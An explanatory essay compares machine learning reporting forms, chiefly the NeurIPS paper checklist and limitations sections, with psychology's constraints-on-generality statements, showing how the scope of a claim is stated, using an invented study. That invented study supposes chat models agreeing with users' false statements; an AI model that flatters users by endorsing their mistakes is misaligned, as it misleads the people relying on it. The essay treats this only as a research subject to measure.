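# What machine learning checklists and limitations sections require about the scope of claims, compared with generality statements

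## The forms and what the scope of a claim means

The standard forms in machine learning research include the checklists, limitations sections and broader-impact statements that conferences have required with submitted papers, and the model cards that developers publish with the models they release. Psychologists have a related form, the generality statement, in which authors name the population their finding applies to and justify the choice. An author can complete most of these forms honestly and still leave readers unsure how broadly a result applies, because the forms' designers were mostly concerned with other problems, such as missing code or social harm.

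The *scope of a claim* is the set of cases its authors apply it to. In machine learning, those cases are models, data, tasks, conditions and dates. The wording of a claim determines its scope, so two teams can run the same experiment, get the same results and publish claims of very different scope.

In an invented example, the four-model study, researchers write 500 prompts, each containing a false statement by a user. They send the prompts to four chat models from two model families, each a line of related models from one developer. All four models tend to go along with the mistake. In the abstract, the researchers write that "language models agree with users' mistakes".

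### Tested sample and target population

The *tested sample* is the set of models, datasets, prompts or people that the researchers examined. The *target population* is the wider set of cases to which they expect the finding to apply. In a poll, for example, the tested sample might be a thousand voters and the target population the whole electorate.

Psychologists have thought about samples and target populations for longer than machine learning researchers have. In *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017) point out that a psychology experiment samples situations and stimuli as well as people. They write that few papers identify the target population, and fewer still justify generalizing to it from the sample. Readers can then assume the broadest population that the wording allows.

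The abstract of the four-model study has this gap. It contains no "all", no "most" and no "the four models we tested", and its authors could have meant any of these populations:

- the four models, in the versions they tested;
- chat models from the two families;
- chat models in general, at the time of the study;
- all language models, including those that nobody has trained to hold a conversation and those that nobody has built yet.

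The choice matters when someone checks the finding. Suppose a critic finds a model from a third family that politely corrects its users. That would refute a claim about all chat models but not a claim about the two families. As the abstract is written, the critic and the authors could argue about whether the new result is a failed replication or evidence of where the effect stops. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay want authors to name the population partly so that anyone who repeats a study can sample from the same one.

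### What a machine learning study samples

The number of models describes only part of a study's sample, and it can mislead because models from one developer usually share training data and methods. For judging whether the effect appears in other families, the four-model study therefore has a sample size closer to two than to four. Its 500 prompts produce 2,000 answers, which is plenty for estimating how these four models behave on prompts of this kind, but they don't add any families.

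A model's version and date are part of the sample too. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of whether models can recognise prime numbers. For both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the version from March 2023 and the one from June performed differently, by as much as 60%, although the product names had stayed the same. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions are no longer available, so nobody can repeat the measurement on them. Researchers can avoid this problem by downloading an open-weight model, one whose developer has released all its trained parameters, and keeping a fixed copy.

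A researcher who tests a closed commercial model also tests the rest of the provider's system. Michaelov and colleagues list hidden instructions placed before the user's text, output filters, web search, and the undisclosed rule for picking each next word. If a chat product agrees with a user's mistake, the cause may be the language model or any of these parts, and an outsider cannot tell which. A claim about that result would then be more accurate if its subject were "chat products" rather than "language models".

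Small differences in prompts can matter as much as the choice of model. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) describes moral dilemmas on which GPT models had appeared to hold human-like preferences. When other researchers changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of the preferences reversed. Lin also reports that trivial changes, such as extra spaces or reordered examples, can shift accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The 500 prompts in the four-model study may cover a wide range of mistakes, but if they all open with "I'm pretty sure that", the researchers have sampled only one phrasing.

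Results also depend on chance. Training usually starts from random numbers determined by a value called the random seed, and a different seed yields a somewhat different model. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) cites studies in which newly proposed methods often did no better than older ones once researchers varied the seed or tuned the models' settings more thoroughly. The four-model study involves no training, but chat models normally pick their words partly at random, so a single answer to a prompt is one of many the model could have given.

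| What the researchers sampled | Tested sample in the four-model study | What the wording of the abstract covers |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Four chat models from two families | Every language model |
| Versions and dates | The versions on offer during the test | Past and future versions |
| Prompts | 500 prompts containing a false statement | Any exchange in which a user is wrong |
| Random draws | The answers the models happened to give | What models do in general |

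### Reproduction, new cases and wording

People easily confuse three questions about the four-model study: whether someone else can reproduce the result, whether it holds in new cases, and whether the wording of the claim matches the cases tested. This is partly because they often use the word "reproducibility" for all three.

*Reproducibility*, in the narrow sense, is whether others can obtain the same result from the same data, code and procedure. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines it in almost the same way. A second team would reproduce the four-model study if it got the same percentages from the same 500 prompts, stored answers and scoring code. Reproducing a result is useful because it exposes careless analysis and missing details, but it gives no information about a fifth model. It also doesn't guarantee that the percentages are right,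 because, as the National Academies committee notes, an undetected error in the code will produce the same wrong number again.

*External validity* is whether a result holds for cases outside the tested sample. The National Academies committee calls this *generalizability* and uses *replicability* for consistent results across studies of the same question, each with its own data. To assess external validity, researchers must test new models, new prompts or later versions, or give a good reason, from theory or earlier evidence, to expect the same result in those cases.

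The vocabulary varies between documents. Pineau and colleagues call work reproducible if the data and analysis both stay the same, replicable if only the data change, robust if only the analysis changes, and generalisable if the conclusion survives a change in both. Under this wording, a result could count as generalisable if it held up after a team wrote 500 similar prompts, recoded the scoring and retested the same four models. The National Academies committee uses its version of the word only for contexts or populations that differ from the original ones.

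A reader can check from the paper alone whether the wording matches the tested cases. When the wording claims too much, Pineau and colleagues call it over-claiming, by which they mean drawing conclusions that go beyond the evidence. They list it with missing code and unavailable training data among the reasons machine learning results are hard to reproduce. Unlike the other problems they list, over-claiming would not show up when someone reran the code.

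A claim can extend past what the authors tested and still count as a match, provided they state a reason for the extension. Without one, they should limit the claim to the sample. Nearly all empirical research generalizes beyond its sample, and a rule against doing so would leave little worth publishing. In the four-model study, for instance, the authors might argue that developers everywhere train chat models on human approval ratings, and that people tend to approve of being agreed with. That argument could be wrong, but readers could examine it.

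The answer to one of the three questions does not determine the answers to the others. If later researchers found the same behaviour in thirty more models, the abstract's claim would have held up by luck. It would still have been too broad when it was published, because it was based on four models and no argument for generalising from them. The sentence "four chat models, tested in March, agreed with most of 500 false statements" matches the sample exactly, but the result may still come from a bug in the scoring code.

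The narrowest kind of claim that Michaelov and colleagues distinguish is the existence proof, which states that at least one system behaved in a certain way at one specific time. Such a claim has no target population beyond the sample. They regard any broader claim as a generalizable claim, including one that only implies generality by crediting a model with a capacity or trait. By that standard, the abstract of the four-model study generalizes in both its plural noun and its present-tense verb. They also hold that findings about a closed model apply reliably only to the specific runs of the specific versions tested. That may be stricter than most readers need. An effect that appears in four models out of four is some reason to expect it in closely related models, though a much weaker reason to expect it in a model that a different developer releases two years later.

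### The forms by date, and who reads them

- **2017, generality statements:** Simons, Shoda and Lindsay propose one for every primary research article in psychology.
- **2019, model cards:** Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, had posted the idea the previous October and present it at a conference in January.
- **2019, the NeurIPS reproducibility checklist:** NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, makes it compulsory after a trial on the final versions of its 2018 papers.
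- **2020, NeurIPS broader-impact statements:** NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) introduces a required passage on ethical aspects and future consequences for society.
- **2021, the NeurIPS paper checklist:** Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, announce a form that builds on both earlier NeurIPS requirements.
- **2022, mandatory limitations sections at EMNLP:** EMNLP (2022), a conference on natural language processing, requires a section under that title.
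- **2023, mandatory limitations sections at ACL:** ACL's *Main Conference* (2022) call sets the same rule for the next annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.
- **2024, REFORMS:** Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2024), in *REFORMS*, publish a 32-item checklist for science that uses machine learning.

Whoever releases a model provides its model card, while researchers fill in the other forms on this list for their own papers. Model cards also have the most varied readers. Mitchell and colleagues intended a record of one or two pages to serve engineers choosing between models, policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a system, and people whom the system affects. A generality statement appears in the discussion section of an article, where any reader can find it, and is most useful to researchers planning a replication. The idea also has support outside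 psychology. In 2019 the National Academies committee recommended that researchers in all fields discuss the "expected constraints on generality" of their results.

Reviewers are the main audience for the NeurIPS forms. In 2019, authors completed the reproducibility checklist when they submitted a paper and again with the final version, and reviewers could consult the answers. For the 2020 impact statements, NeurIPS (2020) told authors that reviewers would check whether the statement was adequate but that no paper would be rejected on that basis alone. Beygelzimer and colleagues put the 2021 checklist in the paper template, after the references, and promised reviewers guidance on how to weigh it. Accepted papers could omit the checklist from the published version that year, in which case later readers never saw it.

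A limitations section is published in the paper, where every reader can see it. EMNLP and ACL both announced that they would reject papers without one before review, and ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service for conferences in the field, has required the section since its December 2023 cycle. ACL also asked its 2023 reviewers not to penalise authors for thinking seriously about the limits of their work. An organiser can quickly check that the heading is there, but a reviewer has to read both the section and the abstract to tell whether the limitations are relevant to the abstract's claim.

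REFORMS is not tied to a single journal or conference. Kapoor and colleagues expect authors to use it while planning and writing a study, referees to request a completed copy if they have doubts, and journals to require one if they choose. The checklist covers computational reproducibility and generalizability in separate sections, so authors who have shared all their code must still address how far their findings extend.

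## What a generality statement contains

In *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, Simons, Shoda and Lindsay set out what their version of the generality statement, the COG statement, should contain. They give four dimensions to cover, rules on what to include, a fixed closing sentence, and three sample statements they wrote for their own earlier studies. They set no template or word limit. The samples range from fewer than 200 words to more than 300.

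### The four dimensions

| Dimension | What authors decide | Example from the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Which wider group the people tested represent | Students at one university, students anywhere, all adults or even all mammals |
| Materials | Which class of stimuli should give the same result | Video clips in which people express mild distress in a variety of ways |
| Procedures | Which steps other researchers must follow closely | Whether participants must sit alone in cubicles or could take part in a classroom or a shopping mall |
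| Historical period | Which social conditions have to stay the same | Attitudes to same-sex marriage, which might differ between a study from the 1990s and one from 2017 |

If authors name all adults as the target population, they accept that a replication with any sample of adults is a direct test of their finding. They should also explain how another researcher could verify that new participants or materials belong to the populations they named. In the sample statement for the study with video clips, other clips are acceptable as long as a separate check confirms that they show distress in varied ways.

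### What to mention and what to leave out

Almost any detail of an experiment might affect its result, so nobody can write a complete list. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay want authors to mention:

- limits that earlier evidence or theory has established, unless nearly every reader would take them for granted (in a study of telling sounds apart, authors need not add that participants must be able to hear);
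- conditions bound up with the subject of the study, even if nobody has shown that they matter (researchers who study party affiliation just before an election should warn that the political climate may have influenced the results);
- factors that experts in the field might consider important, even if untested (if an experiment varies the gender markers in a language, the result may not extend to speakers of languages without them).

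Authors may leave out everything else. They then close with a standard sentence stating that they "have no reason to believe" anything else about the participants, materials or context affects the results.

Simons, Shoda and Lindsay call this sentence *boilerplate*, standard wording that would fit almost any paper. It marks the list before it as complete as far as a paper's authors know. The authors don't deny that factors nobody has thought of may matter. But suppose they tested students in the morning, a second team tests students in the evening, and the effect fails to appear. If the original authors now blame the time of day, readers can see that they didn't expect it to matter when they published. The time of day becomes a new hypothesis to test rather than a ready excuse. The weakness of the sentence is that it is easy to copy, so readers can't tell whether the authors considered other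 factors before pasting it in.

### Evidence and theory as grounds

Authors need reasons both for expecting a result to hold beyond their sample and for expecting it to fail somewhere. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay recognise two main grounds. The stronger is direct evidence, such as earlier experiments that found the same effect in other groups. The other is theory, meaning a prediction that follows from past research but that nobody has tested in the case at hand. Readers should treat generality that rests on theory alone as "not yet supported". The argument about human approval ratings in the four-model study would be a theoretical ground, so its authors could offer it only as untested.

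Reviewers can check whether the cited experiments cover the population claimed, and they can judge a theoretical argument by its plausibility. If authors claim that a finding holds for all of humanity and cite nothing, reviewers should make them support the claim or narrow it.

### A sample statement, clause by clause

One of the three samples concerns a 2013 study by Simons of overconfidence among bridge players. Before each session at a bridge club, players predicted how they would do compared with the other pairs. On average they expected to do better than they did. At the end of the study, though, they remembered their average scores accurately. In the sample statement for this study, the authors make the following points in order:

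1. The players overrated their coming results although they knew their relative skill. The authors treat this as evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people, especially less skilled ones, overestimate their own performance. This is the finding whose scope they are about to set.
2. Researchers have observed the "better than average" effect in many kinds of people and tasks, and the authors' laboratory has unpublished evidence from chess players. Here they give their ground, which is direct evidence.
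3. They therefore expect the result to hold in other areas where people regularly compete against the same opponents in games of skill. This target population is far wider than bridge.
4. Luck plays some part in any bridge session, so the combination of optimistic predictions and accurate memory might occur only in games that mix skill and luck. The authors haven't tested this limit, but it bears directly on what they studied.
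5. A direct replication would use bridge players ranging from relative novices to experts, in their regular game. They should play each other at least weekly, know each other's skill, and not see each other's predictions, which could affect how they play. A second team can check all of this before it begins.
6. The 19-word sentence ends the list.

The expectation about games of skill and the warning about luck support different predictions for chess, which involves almost no luck. If chess players predicted their results accurately, a critic could call this a failure of the stated expectation, and Simons could reply that the warning had covered it. The claim would be easier to test if the authors had written down which result they expected in chess. Readers also cannot inspect the chess evidence, which is unpublished.

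The sample statement for a 2004 study by Lindsay and colleagues shows a benefit and a risk of generality statements. The researchers led undergraduates to "remember" putting Slime, a toy, in a teacher's desk in their first years at school, which had never happened. In the statement, the authors warn readers not to use the study's rate of false memories to estimate how often people falsely remember childhood sexual abuse. This limit is specific and useful because readers could easily make that mistake. But the authors also speculate that the result depended partly on how skillfully the interviewer presented the suggestions. A team that failed to find the effect could hardly prove that its own interviewer had been just as persuasive. Listing several factors like this makes a finding very hard to refute.

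### Method sections and limitations sections

Psychologists already describe their participants and procedures in the method section. That description covers the *proximal population*, the immediate source of the sample, such as the pool of psychology students at the University of Illinois. Most researchers want to draw conclusions about students in general, or adults, rather than about that pool, but the method section contains no argument for generalizing that far. The description of the sample may also be patchy. *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent* (Petrutiu, 2026) examined the method sections of articles in five psychology journals and found that authors report their samples inconsistently.

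A generality statement is harder to distinguish from a limitations section, because authors often discuss their samples there too. Simons adapted the bridge statement from a passage on limitations in the original article. But in a limitations section, authors can describe a weakness without saying where else they expect the result to hold. They might write that they tested only bridge players and that future research should include other groups, which no later result could contradict. If they write instead that they expect the same result in other regular competitions of skill, they make a prediction that a study of club tennis players, for example, could prove wrong.

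The two forms overlap enough for some researchers to merge them. *Psychedelic Research and the Need for Transparency* recommends the COG section as "a structured replacement for the limitations section". Authors would list the features they consider necessary for the effect, those they consider irrelevant, and open questions, such as whether participants' previous use of psychedelics matters. The drawback of a full replacement is that many limitations have nothing to do with scope. A faulty questionnaire, for example, makes a result doubtful even for the people who filled it in.

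Naming the conditions in advance also helps to settle what counts as a *direct replication*, a repeat of a study close enough to the original to test the same claim. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay discuss this in a later comment, *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* (2018). Every replication differs from the original in some way, and researchers can interpret the differences flexibly once they know the result, so often nobody can decide for certain whether the replication was direct. If the original authors have already specified which differences matter, there is much less room for argument. Some disagreement is still possible because authors can specify a condition that nobody knows how to measure, as in the false-memory statement.

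### Claims that reach beyond the sampled population

A COG statement can make a claim broader, despite the word "constraints" in its name. The bridge statement, for example, begins with the members of one club and ends with competitors in games of skill. The ecologist Parker (2017) pointed this out in *Is overstatement of generality an Open Science issue?*, a blog post hosted by SORTEE, a society for open science in ecology and evolutionary biology. Parker has students work out the *scope of inference* of published papers, meaning the conclusions that the sampling design alone can support. Students find this difficult, partly because researchers rarely acknowledge where their inference ends. Parker observes that a COG statement, as Simons, Shoda and Lindsay describe it, will typically extend beyond the scope of inference.

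Parker tentatively suggests that authors write two linked statements. In the first, they would give the scope of inference that follows from the places, species and conditions they sampled. In the second, they would argue that the finding applies more widely and name the additional evidence, such as other studies of the topic or knowledge of the biological mechanism. In a hypothetical example, ecologists who studied one species of songbird in three forests might limit the first statement to that species in forests of that kind. In the second, they could extend the finding to related species, arguing that they all regulate their breeding by day length.

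The 2017 proposal already contains part of this safeguard, since authors must justify the target population and readers should regard purely theoretical extensions as unsupported. Parker's version lets readers see exactly where the data stop and the argument starts, whereas the bridge statement puts both in the same sentence. Two statements would take more space, and authors who dislike writing one may not welcome a second, but separating data from argument would be useful wherever the target population is much larger than the sample.

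### How psychologists word their findings

Most readers first see a finding in the title and abstract, whatever authors write in the discussion. In these sections, psychologists often use *generics*, which are present-tense statements about a whole category with no word such as "some" or "most". An example is "Language models agree with users' mistakes". Callanan, a developmental psychologist, says in UC Santa Cruz (2019) that researchers who observed a particular group of young children may report their behaviour as "what 5-year-olds do".

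DeJesus, Callanan, Solis and Gelman analysed the titles, abstracts and research highlights of 1,149 psychology articles from 2015 and 2016. They found at least one generic statement of results in 89% of the articles. In further experiments, 1,578 people judged generically worded findings to be more important and more generalizable than similar findings in narrower wording. A single generic sentence was enough for an article to count, and some of those sentences may have had good evidence behind them, so the 89% is not a rate of false or unjustified claims.

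In a newer experiment, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people 18 findings from psychology and medicine, each in generic form, in the past tense, or hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely each finding applied on a five-point scale, from only the people studied to all people. On average, the past tense lowered the rating by 0.36 points and hedging by 0.30. Psychologists reacted to the past tense much more strongly than laypeople, by about half a point, and Peters and colleagues note that earlier research with laypeople found no difference between past-tense and generic wording. A change of tense may therefore be noticed mainly by specialists. When given the same survey, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the findings as more widely applicable than laypeople did, so readers who get their science through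 chatbots may also miss this cue about a finding's scope.

When Peters and colleagues asked which wording would best report a typical result, 64% of the human participants chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the bare generic. The preference hardly varied with expertise. If psychologists share it, many of them publish sentences in a form they wouldn't choose if asked. "This study suggests that 5-year-olds share" expresses some doubt about the finding, but it still leaves the scope unclear because it doesn't specify which 5-year-olds the finding applies to.

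Adding a caveat elsewhere in the paper may not change the wording either. *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research*, a 2024 review of medical articles, found that researchers mentioned limits to the generalizability of their results in 335 of the articles (62.9%). Of those 335, 52% still contained claims that went beyond the population studied. The review's figures imply a rate of about 56% for the articles without such a caveat, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The reviewers found reasons that might justify the broad claims in only 27% of the articles that made them.

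These are medical papers, and their caveats were not COG statements, so the result may not carry over. It still points to a possible weakness in the 2017 proposal, which puts the statement in the discussion section and has no rule for the abstract. Authors could follow the proposal and still leave "5-year-olds share" in the title. The psychology blog Replication Index makes a similar complaint, that papers now end with a paragraph admitting that the sample was WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), in a section that rarely affects how anyone interprets the findings.

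### Would authors, editors and reviewers gain from it?

Simons, Shoda and Lindsay concede that publishing rewards the strongest possible claims, but they give authors three reasons to make narrower ones. Stating a limit spares authors the embarrassment of having to narrow a claim later. It also helps other teams sample from the right population, which makes a successful replication more likely. And if the effect is missing in a group the authors hadn't claimed it for, readers will treat the result as a boundary of the finding, when they might otherwise have treated it as a failed replication.

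Simons, Shoda and Lindsay argue that editors want influential papers but also have to protect the field's credibility. If an editor requires the statement from everyone, careful authors don't look less ambitious than careless ones. Reviewers may find a heavily restricted claim less exciting, but their main task is quality control, and an explicit claim is easier to check. Simons and colleagues reject the alternative of publishing broad claims and letting later research narrow them. They argue that strong claims tend to persist after their limits are discovered, and that people often take a failed replication under changed conditions as proof that the effect never existed.

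Much of this depends on everyone taking part. An author who writes the only restricted claim in an issue is alone at a disadvantage, and protection against embarrassment matters little if nobody tries to replicate the study. Parker adds that many journals have their own incentive to promote over-generalization, but still considers a journal requirement the most promising route because there are far fewer journals than scientists to persuade.

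*Mentioning the Sample's Country in the Article's Title Leads to Bias* (Kahalon, Klein and colleagues, 2022) examines whether articles that state a limit visibly are cited less, using 855 articles from four social psychology journals. The country appeared in the title of 47.5% of articles with samples from non-WEIRD countries, compared with 6.7% for WEIRD ones. Articles that named the country in the title had fewer citations if their samples came from outside the United States, but not if their samples were American. The finding is fragile because only 19 articles had both a non-WEIRD sample and a country in the title, and the overall link between titles and citations lost statistical significance in some of the alternative analyses.

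Kahalon and colleagues also ran experiments with 188 American and 274 German students. Naming a country made no difference when students rated the relevance of a single title. When they had to pick two articles out of eight, the Americans favoured titles that named the United States, and the Germans favoured titles that named no country. Stating a limit in the title therefore seems to lose readers mainly when they are choosing quickly among many papers. A generality statement may put off fewer readers, because they reach it only after opening the article. Kahalon and colleagues recommend moving the country from the title to the abstract. However, the burden is uneven if researchers in Nairobi state their limits in the title and researchers in Ohio don't.

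Two other results suggest that restraint neither hurts nor helps authors much. Gard, Shariq, Albrecht and colleagues reviewed 919 brain-imaging studies from 2019. According to their abstract in APS's *New Content From Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*, studies with larger samples were cited more over two years, but studies with fuller reporting were not. In the experiment by Peters and colleagues, findings stated in the past tense scored 0.05 points higher than generic ones for credibility and 0.05 points lower for impact, which covered readers' willingness to share a finding or read more about it. Differences that small are unlikely to affect whether an author writes "5-year-olds share" or "the 5-year-olds shared". Simons, Shoda and Lindsay promise larger benefits, including more successful replications and more tests of boundaries, but these are plausible rather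 than tested.

### Uptake since 2017

Nobody appears to have counted how many papers contain a generality statement, graded the statements for quality, or compared replications of papers with and without one. The available figures cover related practices. Gard and colleagues found that 19.4% of the studies in their brain-imaging review identified a target population. Martingano, Trivedi-Bateman and Gauger (2026) report that authors almost always justified their choice of sample in 1,217 studies published in six leading psychology journals in 2024. However, authors can give a good reason for recruiting certain people without claiming that those people represent anyone else. Americans still made up 59% of the samples.

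Journals have moved towards the proposal without fully adopting it. Psychological Science's *2019 Submission Guidelines* told authors to be frank about limits on the "precision and generality" of their work and referred them to the 2017 paper. *Diversity, Openness, and Generality in Practice*, an audit of 728 articles from the journal published from 2019 to 2024, records a marked rise in "inferential restraint" over those years. The guidelines may have contributed, but sample sizes and the reasons given for them also improved, so authors may have become more careful in general.

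The current guidelines of Psychological Science, updated in June 2026, require authors to consider the limits on generalizability in the discussion and to include the most important limitations in their conclusions and abstract. The 2017 proposal did not require the limits to appear in the abstract. But the guidelines require only limits, so an author can comply without naming a target population or predicting where a replication should succeed.

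The Society for Personality and Social Psychology, known as SPSP, does ask for a population. It is the first of five recommendations in SPSP's *Guidelines and examples for writing an effective constraints on generality section*. The others are to:

- discuss what the ethnicity, social status, nationality and culture of the sample might mean for the finding;
- explain whom the work does and doesn't apply to if generalizing is not its aim, as in much qualitative research;
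- consider how participants' social identities combine, and not only one identity at a time;
- leave room for constraints that later research may discover.

All five recommendations concern people and their circumstances, and they omit stimuli and procedures, two of the original four dimensions. SPSP's *Guidelines for inclusive reviewing practices* also tells reviewers to request a thorough discussion of constraints on generality, especially when a study relies on a homogeneous sample from a dominant group. This could correct some of the imbalance that Kahalon and colleagues found, because authors are least likely to mention the limits of such samples.

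The attitudes and social cognition section of the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology has the most concrete requirement. Authors add a statement of limitations of up to 200 words after the abstract and fill in a table with questions about whether the results would hold in other historical periods and populations. According to the editors' model answer for a study of implicit bias, the main conclusions should be reproducible "with similar US samples in the short term", but changing social conditions may alter them in the longer term. Although the heading is "limitations", this answer includes a target population, a period and a prediction that another team could test.

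## What the NeurIPS paper checklist asks about scope

The 2026 NeurIPS paper checklist has sixteen items, and three of them concern the scope of claims: item 1 on claims, item 2 on limitations and item 7 on error bars. Four more (items 4, 5, 6 and 8) cover what another team would need to reproduce the experiments. Most of the others deal with ethics, licences and research on people. NeurIPS (2026) prints the questions in its LaTeX template, and authors answer each one with "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and a justification of one or two sentences. "N/A" can mean either that the question doesn't apply or that the information isn't available.

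### Claims, limitations and error bars

Item 1 asks whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction "accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope". The guidance under the question is that authors should state their claims there, along with any important assumptions and limitations. The claims should match the results and show how far the authors can expect their findings to "generalize to other settings". This is the closest the checklist comes to a generality statement. The claim in the four-model study's abstract that "language models agree with users' mistakes" would not meet this guidance, because the authors have no grounds for expecting the result in every language model. They could still mention a larger goal, such as understanding flattery in all language models, if they made clear that the paper doesn't achieve it.

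Item 2 asks whether the paper discusses the limitations of the work. Authors should reflect on the scope of their claims, for example if they tested an approach on only a few datasets or with a few runs. They should also consider what affects its performance. A face recognition program may do badly in low light, and a speech-to-text program may be unreliable for captioning lectures because it can't handle technical jargon. Like the limits in a COG statement, these two examples tell readers where to expect failure. But the guidance assumes a new method, and its examples don't include testing only a few models. The main weakness of the four-model study is that it covers only two model families.

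Item 7 is about error bars, the marks on a chart that show how uncertain a number is. Authors should state which "factors of variability" the bars capture, such as the split between training and test data or the random starting point of training. This affects scope because an error bar reflects only what varied in the experiment.

Suppose each family in the four-model study supplied two models, and the four models together agreed with the user in 1,400 of their 2,000 answers, or 70%. If the answers are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 2 percentage points. That is a fair estimate of how much the figure would change if the same four models answered similar prompts. Now suppose one family agreed 90% of the time and the other 50%. The researchers have only those two numbers to estimate the average for chat model families in general. The standard error is 20 points, and with two observations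 the usual 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors either way, or 254 points, which is useless for a percentage. The researchers may report the 2-point margin under item 7, but they should say that it doesn't cover differences between families.

Item 12, on licences, is relevant to scope because it says authors should state which version of any existing model, dataset or code they used. A claim about a closed chat model should also include the test date.

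### Required, encouraged and suggested

NeurIPS mostly uses "should" in the guidance and rarely attaches a penalty. In the table below, "required" means that NeurIPS makes the item part of submitting or publishing a paper, "encouraged" means that the guidance uses "should" or "encouraged", and "suggested" means that the item appears only as an example.

| Demand in the 2026 template | Status | Stated consequence of ignoring it |
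|---|---|---|
| Include the checklist | Required | Desk rejection |
| Answer every item, with a short justification | Required | None |
| Publish the final checklist with an accepted paper | Required | None |
| State the claims early, with important assumptions and limitations | Encouraged | Reviewers will take a "No" or "N/A" on item 1 badly |
| Match the claims to the results and their expected generality | Encouraged | The same warning |
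| Reflect on the scope of the claims | Encouraged | None |
| Reflect on what influences a method's performance | Encouraged | None |
| Write a separate limitations section | Encouraged | None |
| Say which variation the error bars capture | Encouraged | None |
| Name the version of existing models and datasets | Encouraged | None |
| Mention that there were few datasets or runs | Suggested | None |
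| Mention conditions such as poor images or technical jargon | Suggested | None |

NeurIPS threatens to reject a paper without review (a desk rejection) if the checklist is missing, but not for any particular answer. "No" and "N/A" are generally not grounds for rejection, and authors may answer "No" if they give a proper reason, such as that error bars would have taken too much computation. According to the template, however, reviewers will not look kindly on a "No" or "N/A" for item 1, or on a "No" for item 4 (reproducibility) if the paper contains experiments.

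The warning makes item 1 nearly a requirement, so a reviewer learns little from a "Yes". Authors who noticed that their abstract misdescribed their paper would rewrite the abstract rather than answer "No". The item is more useful if it prompts authors to compare their abstract with their results before they submit.

Reviewers can also object directly to an overbroad claim. The quality criteria NeurIPS (2026) gives them include whether the evidence supports the claims well. If they accept the paper but want a narrower abstract, the main track handbook from NeurIPS (2026) lets authors edit the title and abstract, as long as the new version doesn't differ substantially from the submission. Changing "language models" to "four chat models" would probably be allowed, though the handbook doesn't define "substantially".

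NeurIPS also publishes the guidance on a web page, the *NeurIPS Paper Checklist Guidelines*. In April 2026 the page differed from the template in several ways:

- On the page, a justification is optional. The template requests one even for "N/A".
- The warnings about items 1 and 4 are only in the template.
- Item 2 on the page consists of guidance with no question, so it is unclear what a "Yes" would mean.
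- Under item 1, the page has claims matching how far results should generalize, without the words "to other settings".

An author who read only the web page could answer "No" to item 1, leave out the justification and expect no trouble. The template is the safer guide because reviewers see the completed template.

### What no item asks for

No item on the NeurIPS checklist directly asks for a target population, a justification for it, or conditions that might limit the result, which are the main parts of a COG statement. The guidance on item 1 comes close to asking for a target population, but authors can follow it by narrowing the abstract to the tested sample without saying what they expect beyond it. They can also claim that a result generalizes without giving a reason, because the justification field is for defending the answer "Yes", usually by pointing to a section of the paper.

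The examples under item 2 come close to the third, but they describe conditions in which a product performs badly, and a finding can fail to generalize for other reasons. For example, the four-model finding might not hold for models trained to correct people. That isn't a weakness in the method, and an author working through item 2 line by line might not think of it.

Item 9 asks whether the research conforms to the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, which the NeurIPS handbook reproduces. Under the code, authors should assess and communicate how far their datasets are "representative of their intended population", and should support any claim of diverse or universal representation with concrete evidence or examples. NeurIPS may reject papers that violate the code. However, the rule on representation applies to datasets. The four-model study could satisfy it by showing that its 500 prompts represent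 the mistakes people commonly make in conversation, without arguing that its four models represent other models. The rule is also easy to miss, because the checklist question mentions only ethics and authors have to open the code to find it.

### Answers for the four-model study

The authors of the invented study could answer the three items in either of these ways:

| Item | Minimal answer | Good answer |
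|---|---|---|
| 1. Claims | Yes. The abstract and introduction state our contributions. | Yes. The abstract limits the finding to four chat models from two families, in their March versions. Section 5 explains why we expect it in other chat models trained on human approval ratings, which we did not test. |
| 2. Limitations | Yes. See Section 6. | Yes. Section 6 explains that other developers' models may behave differently. It also warns that our prompts are single messages, so the result may not hold in long conversations. |
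| 7. Error bars | Yes. Figure 2 has error bars. | Yes. The 95% intervals come from resampling the 500 prompts and describe these four models on similar prompts. They do not cover differences between model families (Section 4). |

Both versions fit the two-sentence limit, and both would get the paper past the check for a missing checklist. The good answers are true only if the paper contains what they describe, so to give the first one, the authors would have to change their abstract and add an argument about how developers train chat models. They could give the minimal answer to item 1 in good faith while leaving "language models" in the abstract and changing nothing else.

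The good answer to item 1 includes a target population and a reason for choosing it, though item 1 doesn't require either. Conference organizers who want both in every submission could add one line to the guidance, such as "Name the models, data or settings beyond your sample where you expect the result to apply, and say why."

### Why NeurIPS introduced the checklist and what has changed

Beygelzimer and colleagues, the program chairs, introduced the checklist in 2021. Submissions had been growing by roughly 40% a year for five years and had passed 9,400 in 2020, and the chairs thought a field of this size and influence should keep re-examining its norms. Feedback on the earlier NeurIPS forms had also convinced them that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. The chairs wanted authors to at least document problems such as limitations,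 and hoped they would also address them. They also wanted to burden authors as little as possible.

This explains why most of the questions are about disclosure. Authors can answer "Yes" to "Did you describe the limitations of your work?" after writing a single sentence, even a trivial one. Item 1 is about whether the claims are accurate. Authors can't settle that by pointing to a section, and careful readers might disagree.

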